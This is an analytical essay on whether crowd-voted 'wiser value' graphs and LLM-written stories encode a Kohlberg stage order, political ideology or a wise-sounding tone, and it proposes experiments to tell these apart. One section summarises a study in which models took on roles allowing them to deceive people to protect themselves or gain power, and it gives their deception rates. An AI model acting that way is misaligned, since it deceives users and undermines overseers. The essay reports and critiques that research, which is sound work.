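Rest's group accept that moral judgment and political reasoning overlap, but Thoma and colleagues (1999), in *What does the DIT measure?*, reject the claim that political identity can explain DIT scores. *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies* (Narvaez, Getz and colleagues, 1999) mentions 37 statistically significant associations between DIT scores and liberal attitudes, usually with correlations between 0.40 and 0.60. Narvaez and colleagues think moral development partly explains the overlap, because people who come to believe that authorities must justify themselves will often find liberal positions more appealing. Such people can still demand the same justification from the left, and the paper points out that the political correctness of the 1980s drew moral criticism too.

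To separate the two influences, Narvaez and colleagues chose two churches in the same neighbourhood of the Twin Cities, one conservative Baptist and the other liberal United Church of Christ. Fifty Baptists and 46 members of the other church completed every questionnaire. On average, the Baptists gave 32 percent of their DIT rankings to postconventional considerations and the liberal congregation gave 42 percent. The Baptists scored lower even though they had more schooling, which usually goes with higher scores.

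The researchers then tried to predict people's opinions on civil liberties questions, such as whether to ban books by authors involved in "un-American activities". The church people belonged to explained 27 percent of the variation in their opinions. A formula that combined their DIT score, their religious fundamentalism and how conservative they called themselves explained 62 percent. The same formula explained 59 percent among 62 university students. In both samples, the DIT improved the prediction even after the researchers accounted for politics and religion. Narvaez and colleagues conclude that moral judgment and ideology are separate influences, because the DIT should not have improved the prediction if it measured only ideology.

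But the DIT could improve the prediction simply because the researchers had measured ideology crudely, by asking people to place themselves on a single five-point scale from liberal to conservative. Two imprecise measures of the same thing can together predict an outcome better than either one alone, so the DIT might be a second measure of ideology.

The correlations from the two churches are compatible with this. Imagine that a single underlying leaning is all that the four measures have in common. It correlates at 0.92 with opinions about civil liberties, 0.66 with the DIT, 0.64 with political self-description and 0.67 with fundamentalism. (These numbers are invented to fit the data.) The expected correlation between any two measures is then the product of their two numbers. For the DIT and self-description, for example, it is 0.66 × 0.64, or 0.42. Ignoring plus and minus signs, the results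 are:

| Pair of measures | Reported by Narvaez and colleagues | Expected from one leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions and DIT | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Opinions and self-description | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Opinions and fundamentalism | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| DIT and self-description | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| DIT and fundamentalism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Self-description and fundamentalism | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The largest gap is 0.06, which chance could easily produce with 96 people, so the study of the churches can't refute Emler. But the table doesn't prove that there is only one leaning, or show what that leaning would be. Emler could call it politics, and a follower of Kohlberg could just as easily call it maturity.

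The sorting task helps more, because much of what people recognised in it has little to do with politics. Liberals and conservatives can agree that fear of prison is a poor reason not to steal from the druggist. But Emler's claim is about the difference between Stages 4 and 5, and Boom and colleagues say they can't completely rule out his explanation for the highest stages. So there is good evidence that people recognise better reasons when the choice has little to do with politics, but much weaker evidence when the choice is between upholding the law and questioning it.

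### Votes that cross party lines

Voters on a moral graph read a whole explanation of a change from one value to another, while people who take the Defining Issues Test (DIT) read only a fragment of an argument. The voters can therefore judge the explanation without having to guess the rest of it. But a whole explanation also has a tone, which may persuade voters even when the reasoning is weak.

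Voters in the American trial also came from different parties. If half the voters on an arrow are Democrats and half are Republicans, nearly all of a 51 percent majority calling one value wiser could come from one party, but a 75 percent majority must include at least half of each party. Only a large majority is therefore evidence against a purely partisan vote. Since a bare majority is enough to draw an arrow, readers need to see the votes by party, especially for values about authority or personal freedom.

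Agreement between the parties still wouldn't show that voters had recognised a better reason, because Democrats and Republicans might share an idea of how wise people talk. They watch many of the same films, in which the wise character speaks calmly, admits to past mistakes and has learned what really matters. If the narrator of a story talks like that, voters from both parties may say she has become wiser, whatever she has learned. A language model that wrote every story could give all of them that tone.

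This is Emler's objection without the party politics. Voters may know how a wise person would answer, just as his right-wing students knew how a radical would. The usual checks for bias, which compare men with women or Democrats with Republicans, would miss this because all these groups would respond to the tone in the same way.

### Separating the reason from the tone

Researchers could test whether people recognise better reasons or a political voice by varying what the father learns separately from how he tells it. In every version of the homework story, he used to insist on obedience, and his son can't follow fractions. His new value addresses the son's difficulty with fractions in only some versions.

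| | Plain telling | Wise-sounding telling |
|---|---|---|
| The new value deals with the problem | "I look for the part he's stuck on." | "I have learned to be present to the place where he is struggling." |
| The new value ignores the problem | "I let him choose when to start." | "I have learned to honour the rhythm of his own unfolding." |

Each voter would read one of the four versions, all about the same length. Beforehand, a few judges from both parties would read summaries without the father's phrasing and confirm which values deal with the problem. Otherwise the researchers would be relying on their own opinion about which father had learned something.

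If voters recognise better reasons, the two versions in the top row should win far more votes than the two in the bottom row, however the father talks. If voters respond to tone instead, the two versions on the right should win. Both could have some effect, and the experiment would show which effect was larger.

Two more versions would test for the effect of politics. The father would talk about personal responsibility and discipline in one, and about power and his son's voice in the other, but what he had learned would stay the same. A partisan signal would move Democrats' and Republicans' votes in opposite directions, while a shared idea of how wise people talk would move them in the same direction. Researchers could also use Emler's method and ask some Republicans to vote as a Democrat would, and some Democrats to vote as a Republican would. If their votes changed only on the two political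 versions, the word "wiser" would probably carry little party signal elsewhere.

The experiment would need only about 1,550 votes, roughly as many as people cast in the American trial. With just under 400 votes on each of the four versions in the table, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share of yes votes. The political versions would need more votes, because each party's would have to be counted separately.

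The homework story works well because the boy's trouble with fractions is a fact, and a value either addresses it or doesn't. No such fact settles whether a citizen should obey an unjust law. Researchers could use a story about that question to measure how much tone and party language affect the votes. But even after accounting for those effects, they could not tell from the votes whether obedience or disobedience was the wiser choice.

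## Do the published wiser-value comparisons follow a stage order?

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence about what voters call wiser is the arrows they have already produced. Klingefjord and colleagues ended up with 100 arrows but discuss only a few in print. On the abortion question, voters judged "Faith-anchored personal growth" wiser than "Religious Adherence". On the homework question, they judged a value about igniting curiosity wiser than one about instilling discipline. Both results look like steps up Kohlberg's scale, from following a rule to deciding for oneself, though the resemblance weakens when we read the cards.

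### From adherence to conscience

Under "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should pay attention to decisions guided by a person's religious beliefs, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit those beliefs, and the consequences of not following them. The value judged wiser concerns a person's conscience and their own relationship with their faith. Only an overview diagram of the researchers' method links the two values directly, so the path between them in the full graph may have run through other values.

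Kohlberg would probably have suspected a move from the conventional to the postconventional level, but he would have wanted to ask more questions. A believer who worries about the consequences of disobedience might be thinking of hell, which is a Stage 1 reason, or of disorder in her community, which is closer to Stage 4. Conscience is just as ambiguous, since a woman may consult hers because she thinks nobody should decide such things for anyone else, or because it usually agrees with what she wants to do.

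Gilligan would ask who else is involved. The researchers' descriptions of the two cards don't mention the girl's parents, her boyfriend or the child. A woman who turns to her conscience because she has been leaving herself out of her decisions resembles the women who moved from self-sacrifice to honesty. Gilligan would be unlikely to call it growth if she does it to avoid thinking about anyone else.

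For Kegan, it matters most whether she can examine her faith, and neither card shows this. Someone might read widely, doubt for years and then decide to live strictly by her church's teaching. Her card would be about adherence, even though she chose to adhere at Kegan's fourth order. Her neighbour might talk about a personal relationship with God because everyone at church talks that way.

Taylor would look for the mistake that the change corrects. For example, a man who has obeyed every rule of his church might realise that he did it to please his mother, and that the rules were supposed to bring him closer to God. But his story, like Pete's, can be told in reverse, which counts against it by Taylor's test. The woman whose interview produced "Religious Adherence" came close to telling the reverse story.

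### What the participant meant by maturing

The woman was already a Christian when she had a pregnancy scare in college, but she told the chatbot that she was "more concerned about myself" then. She said she had been scared and hadn't fully considered the outcome. She now thinks about how other people would feel. She said she had matured in her faith and turned against her earlier pro-choice view. When she doesn't know what to do, she looks to the Bible.

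Gilligan would recognise part of this as the passage from selfishness to responsibility. Kohlberg could place the student at the preconventional level and the older woman at the conventional one. Taylor could call the change a gain if she really had overlooked something important earlier. All three could accept that she had grown even if they did not share her opinion of abortion.

Her story and the graph don't obviously conflict. On Kohlberg's scale, she moved from self-interest to faith, and the graph adds a step from faith to conscience. She might not see that as a further step, though. As a student, she was a Christian who would have made up her own mind, and a value about personal conscience could sound to her like what she had left behind. Conscience is different from self-concern, as a voter could point out, but she might answer that she couldn't have told them apart when she was frightened.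 That would be a serious reason to rely on scripture, and it doesn't appear on her card.

The card also makes her sound more conventional than she was. Her first message included the argument that the baby feels pain, which doesn't depend on scripture. Halfway through the interview, the chatbot summarized that she paid attention to her own fear and worry, the feelings of others and the full outcome of her actions. The finished card keeps her religious beliefs but leaves out the feelings of others, and the only consequences it mentions are those of not adhering to her religion. If the card had included her concern for other people, the winning value would look less like an advance from obedience to independent thought.

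### From discipline to curiosity

Klingefjord and colleagues explain the homework edge by saying that, when motivation is the problem, discipline and curiosity are both ways to reach something like a sense of achievement, and curiosity is the more effective one.

Many readers will hear "obedience" in "discipline" and see a child escaping from his parents' rules. But the discipline card doesn't involve obeying anyone. It has ChatGPT look for inspiring examples, role models, strategies and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action. A girl who practises the violin before school because she wants to play well has discipline in this sense. The four theorists would therefore find different things in the change:

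| Theorist | How the change might look |
|---|---|
| Kohlberg | Hard to score, because nobody's rights or duties conflict. Kant, who inspired his formal criteria, thought more highly of doing one's duty reluctantly than of doing what one enjoys |
| Gilligan | A gain in attention to a particular person, since ChatGPT should notice when someone's eyes light up. But the relationship between parent and child is missing |
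| Kegan | Growth, if the narrator of the astronomy story can now ask what discipline was for. If curiosity has merely taken over, it is not growth, and the narrator does say that curiosity "was driving me" |
| Taylor | A gain, if the narrator had wrongly assumed that achievement always takes force |

Taylor's reading is closest to the researchers' own and needs no stages. It supports only a modest conclusion, because a woman who has taken up eleven hobbies and kept none of them could learn the opposite lesson. The researchers sensibly limit the advantage to situations in which motivation is an issue, but it still may not help the parent who asked the question. The boy spends all his time at his computer, so he may have plenty of curiosity, but not about his homework.

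The researchers' explanation is also hard to reconcile with their definition of a value, which excludes anything that is merely a means to an end. If curiosity is wiser because it produces achievement more effectively, it looks like a means to achievement, and so does discipline. The researchers could reply that curiosity is also worth having for its own sake, which is surely true. But discipline may be too, and then someone who gives it up loses something that the explanation leaves out. A school could find out which of the two produces more achievement by trying both, without asking anyone to vote.

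### Edges from the first report

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (October 2023), the researchers' first report on the same trial, describes a few more edges. Participants thought it wiser to help a confused person engage with her confusion than to help her follow her intuition. They also thought ChatGPT would do better to help people find a mentor or explore the options than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints, and better still to help them think critically about the viewpoints for themselves.

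If higher stages rely less on other people, the move from mentors to critical thinking is a step up, and the move from a list to a mentor is a step down, because a list leaves readers to make up their own minds. Kegan might count examining an intuition instead of following it as progress. Kohlberg's levels hardly apply to that comparison, since an intuition is neither a rule nor an authority.

In most of these edges, the wiser value has ChatGPT help people think instead of telling them what to do. A good reason for this, unrelated to maturity, is that ChatGPT has never met the girl who asks about abortion. A stranger on a train should also be slow to give her instructions, even if he believes firmly in obedience to God.

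The researchers picked these examples to explain their method, and good illustrations are easy for readers to accept. Readers may accept a change most readily when it resembles their own idea of growing up. The published edges could therefore seem to follow a stage order more closely than the rest of the graph does, and they are too few to show how common the pattern is.

### The pair that participants left unranked

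The best published evidence against a stage order also comes from the homework question. Participants ranked neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment above the other, though someone who shared Gilligan's worry might have expected them to place a child's own interests above family relationships. Klingefjord and colleagues would call a move from curiosity to a healthy family environment a "shift in focus", not a gain in wisdom.

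The strength of this evidence depends on how people voted. In its earlier report, the Meaning Alignment Institute says participants could also vote that two values were unrelated or parallel concerns, an option the 2024 paper doesn't mention. If most people chose that option, they considered the pair and declined to rank it. If they split evenly between yes and no, half of them may have had a stage order in mind. The researchers say participants "agreed", which suggests something closer to the first result, but they don't give the numbers.

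A stage theorist could put both values at the same stage, so this pair is better evidence against a stage order that always ranks independence above attachment than against stage orders in general. That is still useful, because Gilligan and the cultural critics mostly objected to that particular order.

### What the interview changes before anyone votes

Voters might have no stage order in mind and still choose among cards that were influenced by one. People usually begin the interview with goals, norms, rules or slogans, which Klingefjord and colleagues do not regard as values. Since 97 percent of participants finished with a card, the interview turns very few people away, but it changes their first answers into something else.

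Kohlberg's interviewers asked for the reasons behind a rule, but if a man could say only that the law is the law, they scored that answer. When the chatbot asks what good the rule makes possible, it invites him to judge the law by its purpose, which is close to what Kohlberg meant by postconventional reasoning. If the man can answer, his card will probably sound more advanced than his opening remark.

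The researchers have good reasons for looking beyond slogans. A chatbot can't work out what to write next from "pro-choice" alone. People also pick up slogans from campaigns and friends, but they learn what to pay attention to by living by a value, so a campaign would find it harder to instil a value than a slogan. And opponents may agree more than their slogans suggest. The Meaning Alignment Institute suggests that the thought behind "Her body, her choice" might be that people have to live with the decisions they make. An opponent of abortion could accept that.

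These reasons work less well against rules that people have lived by. Unlike someone repeating a campaign slogan, a woman who has kept the Sabbath for forty years has had as much practice at her rule as anyone has had at curiosity, and the rule is quite specific about what she may do on the day. She may keep it because God commanded it, without supposing that it serves some further good. In a footnote, the Meaning Alignment Institute concedes that "There is not always an underlying value beneath a rule" and says that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the person. She may be happy with the result, but participants never vote on the rule she first stated.

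Authority seems especially likely to disappear. The institute gives the example of a participant who wants ChatGPT to tell the girl to talk to her local religious leader, and suggests the reason may be that she should have wise mentors. Many people who give this advice probably mean that, but a Catholic might send her to a priest because he can hear her confession, which even a wise grandmother can't do. In the 2024 paper's examples, the questions about autonomy preserve "Freedom" and "Agency" fairly well. The question about people with more wisdom and experience preserves "Authority" less well, because a person can have both without having any authority.

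The "Religious Adherence" card is evidence on the other side. The chatbot asked the woman who had called abortion murder six rounds of questions, she kept relying on the Bible, and her card reflected that. Participants with ideological opening answers also felt, on average, as well represented as everyone else, which suggests that they did not feel the chatbot was trying to convert them. Feeling well represented is weaker evidence that the cards were complete, because people can approve of a card that leaves something out. The woman said her card was right, "exactly", before adding a condition that it never included.

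If the interview does turn rules into purposes, voters will see fewer conventional values. The arrows might then show little sign of a stage order because the interview changed some conventional values before voters could compare them.

### A blind test of the full graph

The researchers released an online explorer for the whole graph, and the Meaning Alignment Institute says their repository includes a data export. Someone could use those data to look for a stage order without recruiting new voters.

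The researcher would first shuffle the 85 cards and remove the titles, since a title like "Faith-anchored personal growth" suggests which level to assign. Two coders who knew Kohlberg's levels but not the votes would then separately assign each card to a level or mark it as impossible to code. The researcher would report how far they agreed beyond chance and have them resolve their differences before anyone looked at the arrows. Other coders could repeat the exercise with Gilligan's levels or Kegan's orders. The researcher should say in advance which theory is the main one being tested, because one of several theories may fit by luck.

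The researcher would also have to decide which edges to count. The 2023 report mentions 71 potential edges with enough votes, two of which were dropped because people disagreed about the direction, while the 2024 paper has 100 edges. In the 2023 report, a substantial minority was enough to rule out an edge, whereas the 2024 paper requires only a majority to include one. The stricter 2023 rule would leave fewer edges to code.

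Arrows between two cards at the same level point neither up nor down, so a stage order can't explain them. If 80 of 100 arrows were of this kind, a stage order could explain little of the graph, even if the other 20 all pointed upward.

Suppose that coders can place both ends of 60 arrows and that each arrow joins two different levels. If level had nothing to do with the votes, about 30 arrows would point upward, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.9. At the usual two-sided 5 percent level, at least 39 would have to point upward for the pattern to count as more than luck, since the probability with 38 is just over 5 percent. The test could easily miss a weak stage order. If each arrow had a 65 percent chance of pointing upward, at least 39 of the 60 would do so only a little more than half the time.

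This calculation wrongly treats the arrows as independent coin tosses. Many arrows share a card. If ten arrows lead to one popular value, the coders' decision to place that value at the highest level can make all ten point upward. An arrow may also connect the same two values in more than one context, and all the arrows come from three questions. Participants voted on stories close to their own concerns, so the same people may have decided several neighbouring arrows.

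If the 60 arrows formed 12 groups of five, and the five in each group always pointed the same way, there would really be only 12 coin tosses. If 40 arrows pointed upward, that would be 8 groups out of 12, and a result at least that lopsided would occur by luck about 39 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for 60 independent arrows. The real graph is probably somewhere in between.

A better method would keep the arrows fixed, shuffle the levels among the cards for each question several thousand times, and count the upward arrows each time. If hardly any shuffles produced as many upward arrows as the coders' actual levels did, shared cards would be a poor explanation for the result. The coders should also score the stories that voters rejected, in case most stories led upward before voters rejected any.

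An upward pattern could still mean that the higher values were better. To check, other readers could look at each pair of cards and its context, without seeing the arrow or the levels, and say whether either value corrects an omission in the other. If most arrows still pointed upward in pairs where readers found no correction, that would suggest voters were responding to the level itself. If the upward pattern appeared only where readers found a correction, Taylor's account would explain it without stages.

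The interview needs a separate test. Coders could score participants' opening answers and finished cards after someone had rewritten both in the same plain style, so that the format didn't reveal which was which. If the cards scored higher than the answers they came from, the interview would have raised the level before anyone voted. The interview might sometimes lower the level instead. The woman who called abortion murder began by mentioning the baby's pain, and a coder could reasonably score that remark higher than anything on her card.

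## What language models add when they write the comparisons

Participants in the American trial voted on stories that GPT-4 had written. Klingefjord and colleagues did not take their idea of wisdom from developmental psychology, and most voters had probably never heard of Kohlberg. But GPT-4's training text almost certainly included textbooks about his stages. If GPT-4 tended to present later stages as wiser, its stories could have favored the values associated with those stages, even though nobody had asked for that.

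### How two cards became a story

Klingefjord and colleagues publish GPT-4's working for the story about discipline and astronomy. Once it had paired the two values, it answered a series of questions:

1. What were both values really about? Achievement and personal growth.
2. What became clear about the first value? That curiosity can drive growth and achievement more powerfully than discipline alone.
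3. How did each item on the discipline card change? For example, the narrator stops looking for strategies for instilling discipline and starts guiding people towards their passions.

The second question is worded as if something became clear, and none of the questions covers what the narrator might have lost. The researchers intended this because they wanted people to judge a claimed gain in wisdom instead of saying which value they liked better. They therefore had GPT-4 make each change look like a plausible gain. That is a sensible way to present the case for a change, but voters also need to hear the case against it.

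"Personal growth" appears on neither card. GPT-4 introduced the phrase in its first answer, and it remains in the final story, where curiosity leads to growth and achievement in a "more enjoyable and sustainable way". The phrase is so common that it may mean very little, but it can prompt voters to consider which narrator has grown, when the cards mention only things like role models and eyes lighting up.

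GPT-4 also made up the evidence, including the narrator's exhaustion under discipline and the hours he happily spends reading about astronomy. It could just as easily have invented a woman who bought three telescopes and never learned to use them until a teacher made her go outside and observe every night for a month. Voters who say the narrator became wiser may well be right, but they have learned little about whether curiosity is wiser than discipline, because GPT-4 wrote his experience to support that conclusion.

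### Did anyone read the reverse story?

Klingefjord and colleagues write that participants "overwhelmingly converge on the directionality of these transitions". This would be strong evidence if some people had read about a move from discipline to curiosity and others about the reverse, but the researchers do not say whether they showed anyone a reversed story.

GPT-4's choice of direction matters because voters can reject it but can't propose the opposite one. Someone may vote no because she thinks discipline is wiser, because she ranks the two values equally, or because the story didn't convince her. In each case, her vote doesn't add an arrow in the other direction.

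Suppose that 40 people in 100 will say yes to any well-told story. The other 60 stick to their own opinions, with half favouring curiosity and half favouring discipline. A story that leads to curiosity would win 70 votes, and so would a story that leads to discipline, so the graph would show a majority for whichever story GPT-4 wrote.

The finished graph contained a small cycle, which is one sign that GPT-4's stories did not all lead up a single ladder of stages. A path that only goes up can't return to its starting point, so at least one step in the cycle must have gone down or stayed level, wherever the boundaries between stages fall. But a single cycle is little evidence about the other edges.

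The Meaning Alignment Institute reports many instances in which Republicans and Democrats voted for different values but agreed that a third was wiser than either. They may have found common ground, but if both groups read only stories that moved toward the third value, and none that moved away from it, their agreement may partly reflect how the language model wrote the stories.

Klingefjord and colleagues call model bias "an obvious drawback" of their method. They say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people, and suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from participants' conversations. This would be a clear improvement, because voters could then learn from real experiences. In the trial, 70.3 percent of participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, although the stories were about invented people. Real stories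 would still need to be selected fairly, since a model that chose only those about leaving a strict church could produce much the same bias.

### Which stages models sound like

None of this shows that GPT-4 favoured later stages. To show that, we need evidence about how language models talk about morality. Several recent studies have used Kohlberg's stages to describe this.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz's and others about a broken promise and whether a doctor should tell the truth. They posed each dilemma in three ways: directly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 answers.

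| Stage | Models' answers | Kasat and colleagues' human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

86 percent of the models' answers were postconventional, against about 20 percent in the baseline. Even the smallest model averaged 5.17. The type of prompt made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.15), though the average was 5.20 for direct questions and 5.61 for the philosopher prompt.

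Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They think training that rewards ethical-sounding answers teaches models how mature moral reasoning sounds, without the development that normally produces it. This explanation is plausible, but they concede they have shown only a correlation, and some of their results fit it poorly. The type of training had no significant effect overall. A model trained mainly for programming used fewer moral words, as they expected, but scored higher than a general-purpose model of about the same size from the same family (5.33 against 5.00).

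They also argue that the models were not really reasoning about the dilemmas, because each model's stage hardly changed from one dilemma to the next. But the models' choices did change, with nearly all of them breaking the rule in the dilemma about stolen food and nearly all following it in the doctor's case. We would usually consider a person consistent if they gave Stage 5 reasons for both choices.

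They also found that some models gave high-stage reasons for low-stage choices. This is hard to reconcile with Kohlberg's method, because he did not treat choices as having stages below Stage 6.

### How far to trust the 86 percent

The three judges were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3. Their average scores were close, ranging from 5.35 to 5.47, but judges can have the same average and disagree about most of the individual answers. Since developers trained them in similar ways, all three may also overrate answers that talk about rights and dignity, and no human scored the answers to check.

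The human baseline is also unreliable. Kasat and colleagues give only round figures and credit them partly to the Moral Machine experiment, in which people said whom a self-driving car should spare. That experiment did not sort their reasons into Kohlberg's stages. The comparison also depends heavily on the scoring. More than half of Baumrind's Californian parents scored as postconventional under Kohlberg's 1971 manual, and the models would look much less unusual next to them.

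Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Kasat and colleagues compare each model with humans on a measure that runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). One chart gives a range of about 0.20 to 0.76, while another puts every model above 0.60. In the table, 14 percent of the answers fall below Stage 5, but a separate breakdown by model shows such answers from only two models, at about 11 percent each, which would be less than 2 percent of the total. The great majority of answers are at Stages 5 and 6 in every version, so the main finding probably holds, but the reported size of the gap is not very reliable.

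The finding also applies to the moral graph only indirectly. GPT-4 was one of the judges, not one of the 13 models, although its successor GPT-4o was among them and averaged 5.22. Answering a dilemma is a different task from writing a story. None of the prompts asked a model to speak as a frightened child or a loyal party member, so the study doesn't show how well models write such people. A novelist with high principles can write a convincing thug. The important question for the graph is which characters GPT-4 presents as having learned something.

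### Care, loyalty and the language of the question

Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) come a little closer to that question in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, because they asked models which moral concerns matter most. Seven ranked care first, and Gemini ranked fairness first. All eight ranked purity last, with loyalty and authority in between. The researchers compare this ranking to the profile that psychologists associate with political liberals. The models, however, defended it in universal terms, and most added that the order could change with context.

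"Care" in this ranking means kindness and sensitivity to suffering, so a model that puts it first does not necessarily agree with Gilligan. It could still class a daughter's duty to her parents as loyalty, which ranks two places lower. A model with these priorities might easily write a story in which a widow in Bhubaneswar learns to ignore the rule against eating fish, but struggle to write a convincing one in which she comes to see the point of keeping it.

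The models also placed most of their own reasoning at Stages 5 and 6 and spread human reasoning across more of the stages. Neuman and colleagues sensibly treat this as self-presentation rather than proof of maturity. They also report that the models routinely recognised the Heinz dilemma and could summarise the standard debate about it. A model's answer about Heinz may therefore draw heavily on textbooks that print sample answers for each stage.

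Researchers had also given models the Defining Issues Test earlier, in more than one language, but questionnaire answers are a poor guide to what a model would write unprompted.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, asked 14 models to play a teacher and respond to 88 new dilemmas, in English and in Chinese. Nine human experts then voted on whether each response was preconventional (1), conventional (2) or postconventional (3).

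In English, nine of the models averaged between 2.53 and 2.81, so more than half of their answers were postconventional. The other five averaged about 2 in English but between 2.84 and 2.93 in Chinese. Models' moral language is therefore often at a high stage, but the stage can vary, and the same model might write rather different stories in two languages.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the change to cultural norms in the models' training data. That may be part of it, but culture alone would not explain why Qwen2.5-32B scored almost the same in both languages (2.74 and 2.72) while a larger and a smaller model from the same Chinese family each rose by more than 0.8.

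They also conclude that models reason less well about emotionally difficult situations, because scores were lower for dilemmas that set caring or confidentiality against school rules. The difference is small. Across all 14 models, dilemmas about caring averaged 2.41 in English and those about fairness 2.51. In Chinese, the averages were 2.80 and 2.84. Gilligan would also want to know whether the models had less to say about care or whether Kohlberg's levels gave them less credit for what they said, which the scores don't show.

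### Training models to sound like Stage 6

If a model that simply writes stories relies on a ranking of moral stages, that ranking stays hidden. Endo (2026) uses one openly in *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment* and tries to raise models to Kohlberg's highest stage.

GPT-4o wrote 50 dilemmas and a Stage 6 answer to each, which experts checked. Endo trained several models to imitate these answers, then to prefer them to their own initial answers. Two reviewers trained in Kohlberg's scoring rated the models on 20 new dilemmas and agreed closely (kappa = 0.85).

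Endo also tested whether the models would behave better, using 40 more prompts that gave each model a role in which it was allowed to deceive people to protect itself or gain power. Reviewers counted an answer as deceptive if the model went along with the request, and as non-deceptive if it refused or redirected the request towards something ethical.

| Model | Average stage, before and after | Deceptive answers, before and after |
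|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in Japanese | 4.7, 6.0 | 62.5%, 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, in English | 4.9, 6.0 | 45%, 22.5% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 5.1, 5.6 | still high, at 87.5% |
| Llama 3 (3B) | 5.0, 5.8 | still high, at 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.8, 5.7 | 22.5%, 37.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.5, 5.8 | 40%, 50% |

Every model's stage went up, even in a model small enough to run on a phone. Deception fell sharply in one model but stayed high or rose in the others, which suggests that stage scores do not measure how far a model can be trusted.

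The individual results vary in strength. The fall in Japanese, from 25 deceptive answers to 5, is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise in Qwen3-32B, from 9 to 15, easily could be (p = 0.22). Endo reports no significance test for GPT-4o in English, where deceptive answers fell from 18 to 9. The test used for the other two results gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

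The comparison can't establish Endo's view that GPT-4o internalized the principles, Llama 3 learned only the vocabulary and Qwen3 learned to use the vocabulary to justify deception, because the models were trained differently. Endo trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, which may adjust the whole model, and trained the others by a method that adjusts only a small set of added numbers. GPT-4o had also written the answers that all the models were learning to imitate, so it may have had less to learn. Endo acknowledges both problems, and did not measure how often the reviewers agreed about which answers were deceptive. Two entries in the reference list carry notes describing them as merely "plausible", which is another reason to wait for someone to repeat the work.

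Even so, 50 examples were enough to make a range of models sound more like Stage 6. The same could happen by accident with a moral graph. Developers might train a model on the winning values, as Klingefjord and colleagues propose, and then have that model write the stories for the next graph. If GPT-4 slightly favored values of independence, its successor would learn from votes that this preference had helped produce. After a few rounds the preference might be strong, and each graph would seem to confirm the one before.

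### Opposite stories for the same pair

Researchers could first test which directions models propose. They would show several models and a group of people the same pairs of cards from the graph and ask which value is wiser, or whether neither is. Blind coders would assign each card a level on Kohlberg's scale. If a model chose the higher-level card in 80 percent of pairs and people did so in 55 percent, the model would be adding a stage ordering that most people had not applied themselves.

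The missing control is to have every writer produce two stories for each pair, one in each direction, of the same length and set in the same context. The woman with the three telescopes would have a story, and so would the man who discovered astronomy. The writers should include ordinary people and models from at least three developers, since models from a single company may share its habits.

Some of the writers should be people who have made the change they describe. The woman who called abortion murder could write from experience about someone who stops relying on her own judgment and turns to scripture. Her story would probably be better than any model's, and voters who disagreed with her would at least learn what she thought she had been missing.

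Each voter would read only one story about a given pair, chosen at random, and would not know who had written it. A separate group would see the two cards without a story. With 40 pairs, four kinds of writer (people and three models), two directions and 20 votes on each story, the researchers would need 6,400 votes. If each person voted three times, they would need about 2,130 people, a little over four times as many as in the American trial. Votes on the same story tend to be similar, so any extra money would be better spent on more pairs than on more votes per story.

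Suppose the results for discipline and curiosity came out like this:

| Who wrote the stories | Yes, when the story leads to curiosity | Yes, when it leads to discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 75% | 35% |
| People | 65% | 60% |

If curiosity led by 40 points in stories written by models but by only 5 in stories written by people, most of the apparent agreement that curiosity is wiser would have come from the models telling one story much better than the other. If it led by 40 points whoever wrote the stories, voters would probably have preferred curiosity anyway, and the votes of those who saw only the cards could confirm this.

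The second row would raise a different problem. Because the researchers assigned the stories at random, the two percentages describe similar groups of voters. They add up to 125, so at least 25 percent of voters would have said yes whichever story they read. These voters need not be gullible, because a man worn out by his routines and a woman who never finishes anything may both have become wiser, just as the mother who gave up on obedience and the neighbour who returned to it may both have learned something. But if so, their votes do not rank curiosity and discipline. The researchers should leave out the arrow until the context shows which of the two people is asking.
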